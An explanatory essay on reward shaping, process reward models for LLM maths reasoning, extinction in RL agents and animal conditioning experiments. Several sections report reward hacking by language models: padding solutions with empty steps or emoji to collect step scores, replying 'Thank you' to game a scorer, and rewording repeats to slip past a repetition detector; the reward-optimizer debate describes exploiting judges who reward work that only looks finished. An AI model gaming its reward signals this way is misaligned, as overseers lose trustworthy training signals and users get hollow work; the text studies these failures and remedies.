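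The value of every action in a given state therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly the best with shaping is also nearly the best without it. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward, apart from simple rescaling, may make a worse policy look best if the designer has no further knowledge of the task.

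### Why the formula includes γ

Dropping γ and rewarding the plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct formula. This extra term is a small reward for being in a high-scoring state, and an agent that stays in such a state receives it at every step.

Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a score of 0.8, the goal has a score of 0, and reaching the goal gives a true reward of 0.5. If the plain change in score is added to the true reward, staying in cell 4 gives a reward of 0 at every step. Moving to the goal gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the agent stays. It gained the 0.8 on its way into the cell and would lose it by reaching the goal.

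With the correct formula and γ at 0.9, staying gives a reward of −0.08 per step, for a discounted total of −0.8. Going to the goal still gives −0.3, so the agent goes. It gains 0.5 by doing so, which equals the true reward.

When γ is 1, the two formulas are identical, and the agent can keep the 0.8 again. This is consistent with the theorem, because Klassen states that the undiscounted version assumes every policy eventually ends the task, and an agent that stays in cell 4 never does. The assumption does hold for a language model that writes answers of limited length.

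The score of the final state also matters. Suppose a run can end at a goal or in a pit, and the designer gives the pit a score of 0.8 because it is close to the goal. The agent can then end the run in the pit and keep the reward it got for moving there. Setting the score of every final state to 0 prevents this.

### What shaping can and cannot change

A good score should estimate how much reward lies ahead. For a grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they estimated the remaining reward from the number of flags it had already collected.

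The ideal score would be V∗, the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor with γ at 0.9, cell 4 has a value of 1. Moving right from there gives a reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, staying gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and moving back to cell 3 gives 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice. When the agent collected this value of 1 as a reward at every step, it stood still forever. The conflation that Marklund and colleagues describe is therefore a fault in how the designer turns a value into a reward, and value estimates can be excellent guides if the designer rewards only changes in them. An actor–critic agent like Barto's already trains its actor this way.

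In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with the scores as its value estimates. For a wide range of ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically, so shaping gives the agent a head start without changing its goal.

A misleading score can still waste a lot of training time. Suppose the designer gives a dead end a score of 1 and the cell outside it a score of 0. By Wiewiora's result, the agent behaves as if its initial estimate for every action in the dead end were 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ at 0.99, one attempt to leave lowers the estimate for leaving to 0.9, while each stay lowers the estimate for staying by only 0.1%. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate would stay about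 105 times before trying the exit again. It eventually gets out because the best policy hasn't changed, but a short training run might end first.

Exact shaping never changes which policy is best, so it can't fix a faulty reward. If circling is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping.

### A language model that kept adding steps

Language models now provide the clearest experimental evidence on rewarding a score at every step. When a model solves a mathematics problem, it usually writes its reasoning in steps. A program can check the final answer, but that gives only one reward for the whole solution. A process reward model is a second network that scores each step, typically between 0 and 1, so that training can reward the intermediate steps.

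Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores help. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics questions. The model received a reward with a weight of 5 for a correct final answer, and in some runs it also received the score of every step, with a weight of 1.

To produce training data for the scorer, another model completed each partial solution eight times. A step was labelled correct if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer. The score therefore estimates whether the problem is still solvable from that point, which is closer to a value than to a reward. A line such as "Step done" leaves a solvable problem solvable, so it should get a high score. This becomes a problem when the model being trained collects that score again for each such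 line.

The trained model wrote more and more short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one sample, it had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later it wrote steps such as "ready" and "nothing". The sample's total return reached 146.42, and because no step can score more than 1, it contained well over a hundred steps.

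The scorer rated the last steps as poor, giving them only 0.12 to 0.20. But any score above 0 increases the total, so the model got a higher total by writing a bad step than by stopping. A more accurate scorer would have slowed this growth but not ended it.

Gao and colleagues then padded a correct solution themselves, by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence, and compared its return with that of the original. Summed scores strongly favoured the first two kinds of padding. A fixed penalty for each step didn't prevent this, and dividing the total by the number of steps also failed in some cases. With enough repetitions of the last sentence, both methods ranked the padded solution above the original.

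### Clip and Delta

They proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

Clip reward = min(score − η, 0)

With the threshold η set to 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.68. Because no step receives a positive reward, repeating steps can't increase the return. In the tests that added nonsense as padding, the return fell as the padding got longer.

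The second, Delta, pays for the difference between neighbouring steps. In a solution with K steps:

Delta reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1, for steps before K − 1

Delta reward for step K − 1 = its own score

Delta reward for step K = 0

If the solution about the number sequence had stopped after its first five steps, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, summing the scores would have given a total reward of 4.78. Delta would have given the steps rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, for a total of 0.98. Delta's total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

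To compare the rules, suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The model then inserts ten copies of the first step before the last one, and each copy also scores 0.9.

| Rule | Original solution | With ten copies | Incentive to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of scores | 2.4 | 11.4 | unlimited |
| Sum, minus 0.1 per step | 2.1 | 10.1 | unlimited while copies score above 0.1 |
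| Average score | 0.80 | 0.88 | limited |
| Clip, with η at 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | none |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | none in the total |

Averaging limits the gain because an average can't exceed the highest score, but it still rewards the model for adding strong steps to offset a weak one.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, the reverse of the order in potential-based shaping. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, and Gao and colleagues prove that these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The last step gets only the reward for the answer. A high-scoring step that prolongs the solution can therefore receive up to 1 more in credit than a step that ends it. The extra credit can't accumulate, and the reward for a correct answer is five times as large, so the incentive to prolong solutions is bounded. Potential-based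 shaping would remove this incentive, since a copied step that leaves the score unchanged would earn nothing.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The first column of results uses the model's most likely answer and the second uses randomly sampled answers.

| Reward during training | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
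| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The figures for summed scores come from the end of the first pass through the training data, when the model solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. It later got even worse. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, with accuracy falling from 29.66% after the second pass to 12.36% after the fifth.

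Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less certain that they make step scores worth using. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, adding both corrections changed the accuracy of the most likely answer on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points. The accuracy of sampled answers improved for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are small and come from single runs, and most of the models already had strong mathematical training.

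### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) changed how the scores combine, so that the value of a solution is the score of its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one receive that score as their return, and later steps receive 0. Designers already chose among finished solutions by their lowest score, and Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule during training.

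In the three-step example, the solution is worth 0.6 with or without the ten copies. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the rule removes the incentive to repeat steps.

The comparison with summing used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and a scorer trained on human judgements of whether each step was correct. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received rewards for some correct answers. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The model had learned to describe how to solve a problem without solving it, because these planning steps scored well, while the calculations that should have followed risked a low score.

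Training on the worst step stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached an average of 49.3%. Around step 270, the scores rose while the rate of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step of a solution from left to right, with no information about whether more steps follow, so it gives a high score to a polite opening even when that is the whole answer. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

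The rule that removed the incentive to write too much had created an incentive to write too little, because a solution with no real steps contains no bad step. A similar problem appeared in a related experiment, where Cheng and colleagues compared each solution with the average score per step of other solutions. Longer solutions received a larger penalty, so the model learned to write everything as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the scorer used to tell steps apart.

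Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented the late failure, and the average score across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. A model trained only on checked answers for all 8,000 problems reached 48.3%. Most of this difference comes from AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged about 46% and each reward alone about 45%. The combined reward also had the best overall average on two other starting models, though by smaller margins. The small amount of true reward seems to have improved stability more than accuracy.

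### Steps that can only lose reward

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, replaced the separate scores with a single running estimate. Their scorer predicts h, the probability that the current step is the first to go fatally wrong, given that all the earlier ones were sound. The chance that the solution is still on course after several steps is the product of the values of 1 − h. Each step earns:

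reward = log(1 − h)

A probability can't exceed 1, so this reward is never positive. A step with no risk receives 0, a step with a 1% risk receives about −0.01 and a step with a 50% risk receives −0.69. If the scores in the three-step example were values of 1 − h, the original solution would receive a total of −0.72 and the padded one −1.78. Repeating a step can't increase the total, and each copy reduces it slightly if the scorer assigns that copy any risk.

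Zhang and colleagues measured repetition with a repeat score, which is the share of two-word or three-word sequences in an answer that duplicate an earlier one, whichever share is higher. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary process rewards, without checking any answers, the reward climbed quickly, accuracy fell and the repeat score came close to its maximum of 1. With the new reward, training stayed stable. The model solved 77.8% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 71.6% for ordinary process rewards, 76.0% for the worst-step method and 76.2% for a model trained only on checked answers.

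Making every reward negative is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also took the logarithm of ordinary step scores, which gives rewards that are never positive. The model's answers quickly became very short, as expected when each step adds a penalty, and accuracy was 71.4%. But answers also became very short when they used 1 − h without the logarithm, even though that reward is never negative and should have favoured longer answers. The sign of the reward therefore doesn't fully explain when a model pads its answers or cuts them short.

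Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from Ng and colleagues' formula, with γ set to 1 and the logarithm of the running estimate as the potential. But the formula's guarantee doesn't carry over. It ensures that the added reward doesn't change which policy is best under a separate, true reward, and the runs without checked answers had no true reward. The potential also doesn't return to 0 when the solution ends, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the scorer's final estimate that the solution is right, and the model trains to maximise that estimate. If Zhang and colleagues had set the final potential to 0, every solution would have earned the same total and the model would have had nothing to learn from.

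Changes in a learned score can guide the agent without altering the goal when they are added to a true reward. If the score is the only reward, though, it becomes the goal, and a wrong answer that the scorer misjudges as correct earns as much as a right one. Limits on repetition don't help with this kind of error, because a single mistake is enough to earn the reward.

### Penalising repetition directly

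The most obvious remedy is to detect loops and penalise them, but the detector is a weak point. Cheng and colleagues found this when they doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that also used checked answers. Up to step 360, none of the correct solutions were highly repetitive. At step 361, the model produced a few that reached the right answer but were full of long repetition. The answer checker accepted them, so training reinforced the whole text, including the repetition, and by step 365 the model had collapsed.

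Cheng and colleagues then tried giving such solutions no reward, marking a solution wrong if it had more than a set amount of identical repeated text. This made little difference, because the model learned to repeat the same content in different words, which their measure couldn't detect. This kind of penalty removes the incentive only for the forms of repetition the designer anticipated.

A length penalty needs no detector, but it also penalizes useful steps. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, use one in a small experiment that rewards a model for producing a particular film quotation anywhere in its answer. Without the penalty, the model could give long, rambling answers that are more likely to include the right words. The penalty is easy to set here because the designers know how long the ideal answer is. In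 other tasks, as with the step penalty in the corridor, a penalty large enough to stop padding could outweigh the reward for finishing a long solution.

Updating the scorer as the language model changes can catch exploits that nobody foresaw. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the scorer and training the model. Each round raises the scorer's rating of expert solutions and lowers its rating of the model's failed attempts, so a new kind of padding should earn less reward once it appears among the failures. To reduce exploitation, the method also averages the step rewards when training the scorer. This keeps long solutions from dominating the scorer's training, but the model learns in a separate step, so averaging alone doesn't determine how much reward the model gets for an extra line of reasoning. The method also needs expert solutions and a way to tell which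 attempts failed, so a designer who can use it already has the true reward for at least part of the training.

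## What a learning algorithm does when the true reward stops

In the previous sections, the agents could still have earned the true reward, but a learned signal kept them from it. The true reward can also stop, because the designer removes it or the world changes. An agent that keeps learning should then gradually give up the behaviour that used to bring the reward. Psychologists call this extinction. How fast extinction happens depends on how the learning rule carries the effect of the missing reward back to earlier actions, and under some rules extinction never happens.

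### Extinction along a chain

Suppose an agent passes through three states, A, B and C, and used to receive a reward of 1 on leaving C. With γ at 0.9, the correct values were 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. The reward then stops, but the agent keeps applying the one-step temporal-difference update after every move, with α at 0.5.

On the first unrewarded run, the move from A to B produces no error, because 0.9 × 0.90 is 0.81, the value A already has. Neither does the move from B to C. Only the last move produces an error, which lowers C's value to 0.50. On the second run, B's value falls from 0.90 to 0.675, halfway to its new target of 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. A's value doesn't change until the third run.

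| Unrewarded runs | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

The step nearest the missing reward loses value first, so the agent keeps starting the chain after the last step has lost most of its value. If the agent can choose before each run between the chain and another task worth 0.6, it runs the chain four times without reward before switching.

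Values take longer to fall in states further from the missing reward. At this learning rate, a state k moves away loses half its value after 2k − 1 runs. That is one run for C, five for A and 19 for a state ten moves away. With α at 0.1, the state ten moves away needs nearly 100 runs.

In a task that ends, the discount factor γ doesn't change these extinction times, because it lowers the values in the chain by the same proportion before and after the reward stops. But in a loop without reward, a false value fades only because of the discount.

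An actor–critic agent uses the same errors to train its actions. On the first unrewarded run the errors are 0, 0 and −1, so only the last action weakens. The error for that action halves on each run (−1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on), so the errors add up to −2. Once the critic predicts no reward, the error is zero and the actor stops changing. If earlier training made the action very likely, errors totalling −2 may not be enough to undo that, and the agent can keep taking the action even though it no longer predicts any reward from it.

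### Learning from whole outcomes

Some methods wait until the run ends and then move every state's estimate towards the return that followed. After one unrewarded run, these methods would give the three states values of 0.405, 0.45 and 0.50, and the agent would switch to the other task at once. An agent that stores the run and applies the one-step updates in reverse order falls in between, with 0.709, 0.675 and 0.50.

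Learning from whole outcomes requires the run to end and something to compare the outcome with. REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. It changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. If the return is 0, the probabilities don't change, so the agent keeps the policy it had when the reward stopped. Designers usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average recent return. A return of 0 then lowers the action's probability until the baseline has also fallen to 0.

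Many methods for training language models use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If the reward stops for all the answers, each score equals the average. The reward then produces no update, and the old behaviour stays unless another part of the training changes it.

### Extinction under Ward's rule

Ward's maze shows how behaviour would become random again under his rule after the reward stops. The following calculation is not Ward's. It assumes that each update corrects the whole error and that the target still returns to the start after reaching the old goal. The reward node's activation is 0.857 in the centre, 0.9025 in the middle of the right-hand column and 0.95 in the top right corner.

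On the first unrewarded run, the first three moves lead into cells where the signal exceeds the threshold of 0.8, so the rule strengthens them. The fourth move leads to the old goal but brings no reward, so the rule randomises that move and trains the reward node in the corner towards 0. On the second run, moving into the corner no longer counts as a success, so the rule randomises the third move. Extinction spreads back from the goal one cell per run, so the first move is strengthened on three unrewarded runs before it fails. Unlike the actor–critic agent, Ward's agent can't keep an old habit when the signal has gone, because every failure pushes the motor nodes towards 0.5.

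The random moves can interrupt this process. If they take the target from the corner back to the centre on the second run, the signal there still exceeds the threshold. The centre's learned output then sends the target forward again, so it may start to move back and forth between the centre and the right-hand cell. With a discount, both signals fall and this movement soon stops, as the detour into the corner did in the tracking task.

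Without a discount, neither signal would fall, because each cell would copy the other's activation. The target could move back and forth between the two cells for as long as training continued. Removing the true reward would then have replaced a working route with a permanent loop around an intermediate proxy.

### Proxies that still pay

A proxy that the agent collects as reward at every step does not extinguish either, because the reward that the learning rule uses has not stopped.

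Withdrawing the true reward can even start a fixation that the discount had prevented. In the earlier example of a proxy that gave a reward of 1 per step, the agent went to the goal at a γ of 0.9 because leaving was worth 13.12 and staying was worth 10. If the goal stops giving reward, the value of leaving falls to 0 while the value of staying remains 10. The agent correctly gives up its route to the goal, but it then settles at the proxy. To end the fixation, the designer has to remove the proxy reward or retrain the reward function that produces it.

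### How long old behaviour lasts in experiments

One way to measure persistence is to move a reward. Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, trained five kinds of agent in three small grid worlds, each with two possible goal locations. The reward was at one location for 10,000 runs and at the other for the next 10,000. Some cells contained lava, which ended the run with a reward of −1.

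Two of the agents used Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The other three used a successor representation, which splits value into a table of expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and a list of the reward in each state. When the reward moves, the agent can correct the list and combine it with the old table to get new values for every state.

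After the move, the successor agents' policies changed sharply over a short period, while the Q-learning agents' policies went on changing for much longer. Sargent and colleagues explain that the Q-learning agents kept heading for the old location, which made them less likely to discover the new one. This happened even with a learning rate of 1. In the three-state chain, that rate would erase C's value on the first unrewarded run, but A's only on the third.

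In the hardest grid, the best agent relearned about 3.5 times as fast as the next best. It combined a successor representation with the ability to repeat an action up to seven times per decision. This ratio overstates the difference in extinction speed, because the agents also had to find the new goal, and repeating actions helps with searching.

To separate these effects, *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) controls what the agent experiences after the change. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". The grid is 25 by 4 cells, with an exit at each end. At first, exit T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so a trained agent heads for T1 from most of the grid. T1's reward then drops to 1. For a time the agent starts only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave without ending the run, so it can learn that T1 has become worse but gets no new experience of the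 rest of the grid. Finally it starts from anywhere, and the researchers pause training at intervals to test whether it goes to T2 from the middle of the grid.

Regret here is the share of failed tests summed over the training steps, so a regret of 1,000 is equivalent to 1,000 steps of complete failure. The table compares agents that learned the new task from scratch with agents that had first learned the old task and then the change around T1.

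| Method | Regret from scratch | Regret after the old task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Learned model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| One-step model, limited planning | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two-step model, limited planning | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five-step model, limited planning | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The agent with full planning had learned a model of where each action leads and what reward it brings. It recalculated all its values from the model, so what it learned about T1 changed its policy across the whole grid before the agent left the zone. Q-learning needed tens of thousands of steps to do the same. Sarsa(0.95), which passes each error back along much of the path instead of one step, had less than half of Q-learning's regret. This fits the chain calculation, but Sarsa(0.95) also learned faster from scratch, so most of the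 gap comes from its faster learning in general.

The five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after an action. Those predictions depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning the model, when it was heading for T1. They biased the agent toward the old route so strongly that the earlier training brought no benefit.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned neural model and had set records on Atari games. In a version of the mountain-car task with two exits, MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which learns without a model. MuZero's regret was still well above 0, even though the task is simple.

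Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test pass or fail. An agent passes if it finds nearly the best policy for the whole grid when its only experience since the change comes from the zone around T1. Three agents with learned models did equally well on the original task, but only one passed. It used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. Of the other two, one updated only the value of the state it was in, and the other used a two-step model. Both scored worse than Sarsa, which still walked to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

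Incomplete extinction probably explains the pacing of the agent that updated only its current state. Cells near T1 had their new, low values, while cells further away still had values calculated from the reward of 4. An agent that reaches the edge of this low-value zone turns back towards the higher values, and a few cells later the same values lead it forward again. The values don't change during the test because learning is switched off.

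Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn models from camera images, also adapted poorly when a simulated arm had to switch between targets. These experiments show that an agent can learn that a reward has shrunk and still behave elsewhere as if it hadn't. They don't measure extinction in the strict sense, because T1 still gave some reward and a better option was available.

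### Old experience, low learning rates and little exploration

Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that they sample at random for training. After the true reward stops, the buffer still contains rewarded runs. Suppose it holds 100 records of the last step in the chain, all with a reward of 1, and each new record replaces the oldest. If the agent trains until its estimate matches the average in the buffer, C's value takes 50 unrewarded runs to fall to 0.5, compared with one in the table above. If the agent never deletes records, the value takes 100 unrewarded runs to fall to 0.5 and 900 to fall to 0.1.

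Deleting the oldest records sooner would speed this up, but the agent would also lose what it knows about places it hasn't visited recently. As a compromise, *local forgetting* removes old records only near where new ones arrive. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) applies the idea to PlaNet and DreamerV2. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares it with another design and adds a version of the arm task in which the targets no longer have fixed positions. Stored experience can also help extinction, because once the record of the reward is up to date, replaying old moves carries the change back to earlier states without new visits.

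Wan and colleagues point out that some methods reduce the learning rate or exploration over time, on the assumption that the task won't change. In the extreme case, an agent averages all the outcomes it has seen, so after 1,000 rewarded runs it needs 1,000 unrewarded ones to halve its estimate. In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, cutting Sarsa's learning rate to a tenth raised its post-change regret from 14,920 to 134,820.

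Without exploration, an agent can keep repeating a behaviour even as its value falls towards 0. A's value in the chain approaches 0 but never reaches it. If the agent has never found reward anywhere else and estimates every alternative at 0, the chain remains the best option by an ever smaller margin, and an agent that always takes the best option will repeat it forever. Occasional random actions give it a chance to find something better. Exploration also mattered for MuZero, which did worse with either too little or too much noise in its search. Its regret was 2,240 with the noise set to 0.2, compared with 5,930 at 0.1 and 4,350 at 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, it no longer learned the right policy.

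### Policies with frozen weights

This kind of extinction happens only if the agent keeps learning. If the learning rate α is 0, the three values in the chain stay at 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 no matter how many unrewarded runs follow. Developers often freeze an agent's weights at the end of training, and the agent then keeps any proxy it has acquired.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent in a maze game with keys and chests. Only opening a chest gave a reward, and each chest required a key. During training, keys were scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

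This resembles proxy-reward fixation but has a different cause, because no signal reinforced the useless behaviour during the test. Further training might have removed it, but only if collecting a surplus key reduced the agent's return. If the detour for a key takes ten steps, a γ of 0.99 lowers the value of the next chest by about 10%. With γ at 1 and no time limit, the detour would not reduce the return, so training would not discourage it.

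An agent with a memory can change its behaviour in response to new information even when its weights are frozen, and so can a language model whose prompt describes a change. Whether either would abandon a task that no longer brings reward depends on what training has made it pursue.

### Reward as a training signal or a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but does not usually become its goal. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is processing rubbish, bins and movements at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. Suppose the AI later works out that the button triggers training. Pressing the button itself would make the AI more likely to press it again, but its training so far has given it no reason to pursue that.

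Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He accepts that training selects for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, but it selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. He later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Some other algorithms provably reach the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume conditions that a real agent couldn't safely meet, such as trying every action.

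Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, disagreed. He argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would earn more by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. This needs no unusual exploration, because real reward signals are imperfect. A human judge may, for instance, reward work that looks finished but isn't, and only an agent that pursues reward takes advantage of this.

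Turner replied that training can only reinforce what the agent does. An agent that understood this could avoid experiences that would change its goals, and so might never try the actions that would turn it into a reward optimizer. The reply works only for an agent that already has goals and can predict how training would affect them. Christiano's argument has weaker assumptions, since training would push any agent toward optimizing reward if it sometimes reasons about its reward and earns more when it does.

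*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when each side would be right. It divides the attempts of the AI being trained into those that reason about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills, and assumes that training increases whichever kind earns more reward. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage that the task-specific skills don't quickly make up, or if it improves much faster. More varied environments tend to favor it because the same reasoning works in all of them, so it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. The mathematical model leaves out the possibility that improving one kind of attempt might also improve the other, and nobody has yet checked its predictions against real training runs.

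In December 2025, Turner withdrew his earlier argument that an agent would develop other goals before it knew what reward was, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce one by itself.

Extinction offers a possible test of whether a model pursues reward itself. Suppose a developer freezes the model's weights and truthfully tells it that a task no longer earns reward. A reward optimizer should stop trying on the first run, while a model that pursues the task, or a proxy for it, should continue. However, a language model might also stop because it took the message as an instruction to stop.

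## What animals do when the food stops

Psychologists usually study extinction by teaching an animal to work for food and then withholding the food. In the same situation, a temporal-difference agent gives up a chain of behaviour starting with the step nearest the missing reward, and Ward's agent returns to random behaviour. Animals do some of this, but they can also keep working for a signal that no longer leads to food, or resume a behaviour they had given up.

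### Clicks and buzzers without food

In 1938, B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a bar that produced a click and a food pellet, then stopped the food. The bar still clicked for half of the rats, and they pressed it more times before giving up than the rats whose bar was now silent.

The rats with a silent bar may have stopped sooner because they no longer heard a click that reinforced pressing, or because a silent bar differs more from the bar they had trained with. A stricter test, like Skinner's with the click, uses a new response that has never produced food.

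In tests of this kind, the signal usually loses its effect quickly. In 1957, Donald Zimmerman found a way to make it last. He first taught thirsty rats that water followed a buzzer, then gave the water less and less often until it followed only one buzzer in ten. Next he gave them a bar that sometimes sounded the buzzer when pressed but never produced water. The rats learned to press it and kept pressing for much longer than animals trained with earlier methods.

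Animals usually persist longer after intermittent reward than after constant reward, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. A simple temporal-difference agent would do the opposite. If water is worth 1 and we ignore delay, a buzzer that always brings water has a value of 1, and a buzzer that brings it one time in ten has a value of 0.1. Once the water stops, both values fall by the same proportion with each buzzer, so the intermittent buzzer should lose its influence first. One explanation for the animals' persistence is that they can't easily tell that anything has changed. If water used to follow one buzzer in ten, a run of 20 buzzers without water had a 12% chance of happening anyway, whereas if water used to follow every buzzer, even one without it is new to the animal.

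In a later version of Zimmerman's experiment, pressing the bar also let the rat into a runway. Wike and Platt, in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, found no significant difference between rats that got the buzzer with runway access and rats that got access alone. The rats may have been working for a chance to run, though this result doesn't prove that the buzzer had no effect.

### The order in which a chain weakens

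The clearest support for the predicted order comes from pigeons. In *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance*, Williams, Ploog and Bell (1995) trained each bird on two chains of three links. Each link had its own stimulus, and the last link ended in food. When they stopped the food and left out the last link, pecking declined faster in the middle link than in the first.

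They also tested how devaluing the last link of a chain affects pecking in the link before it. Before extinction, they presented the two last-link stimuli by themselves, and only one still led to food. They then ran both chains without food. In the first session, the birds pecked equally in the two middle links. A difference appeared as extinction continued, but only if the last-link stimuli were present. A one-step update predicts this, because it lowers the middle link's value only when the agent moves into the last link.

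Pecking rates in the first link never differed, although the algorithm predicts a smaller, later difference there. In the previous section's three-state chain, setting C's value to 0 before extinction would lower B's value by up to 0.45 and A's by up to about 0.30, compared with a chain whose last link kept its value. An effect of that size might be too small to detect in pecking rates, or there might be no effect.

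Experiments with rats fit the algorithm less well. Thrailkill and Bouton (2015), in *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors*, trained 32 rats to make two different responses. While one light was on, pressing a lever turned on a second light, and while that was on, pulling a hanging chain produced a pellet. Each step took four responses on average. (For half of the rats, the lever and the pull swapped places.)

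For four sessions, three groups then saw only the second light, 30 times per session and without food. One group could press and pull, another could only pull, and the third could do neither. A fourth group stayed out of the boxes and was only handled. Thrailkill and Bouton then tested the press by itself, with no second light and no food. After the first five trials, the two groups that had pulled without getting food pressed less than the other two. The rats that had only watched the light did not differ reliably overall from the handled rats.

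If the second light's value had been reinforcing the press, watching the light without food should have lowered that value and weakened the press. The results also don't fit a one-step update, which would not have changed the value of the press until the rat went from the first light to the second. That never happened in the test, so all four groups should have given up at the same rate. Thrailkill and Bouton concluded that the rats had linked the two responses directly and had to learn to withhold the pull. The missing devices complicate this conclusion, since rats with nothing to pull may have treated the box as a different place.

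In a second experiment, Thrailkill and Bouton taught rats two separate chains of responses, then extinguished the last response of one chain. The first response of that chain weakened, while the first response of the other stayed close to the level in untreated rats, so general frustration did not cause the weakening.

Their earlier experiments had also shown the reverse effect, with rats pulling less after they had pressed without reward. Temporal-difference learning has no obvious way to produce this, because it passes values only backwards, from later states to earlier ones. In *Associative Structures Underlying Discriminated Three-Response Behavior Chains*, Michaud (2021) found effects in both directions in longer chains, mainly between neighbouring responses. Extinguishing the second response weakened the first, but extinguishing the third did not. Extinguishing either the first or the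 third weakened the second.

A similar dependence may arise in sequences that nobody has taught. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes recent experiments in which animals could lick a spout and press a lever. Removing the lever gave them more time to lick, but they temporarily licked less, as if they had learned to lick first and press second.

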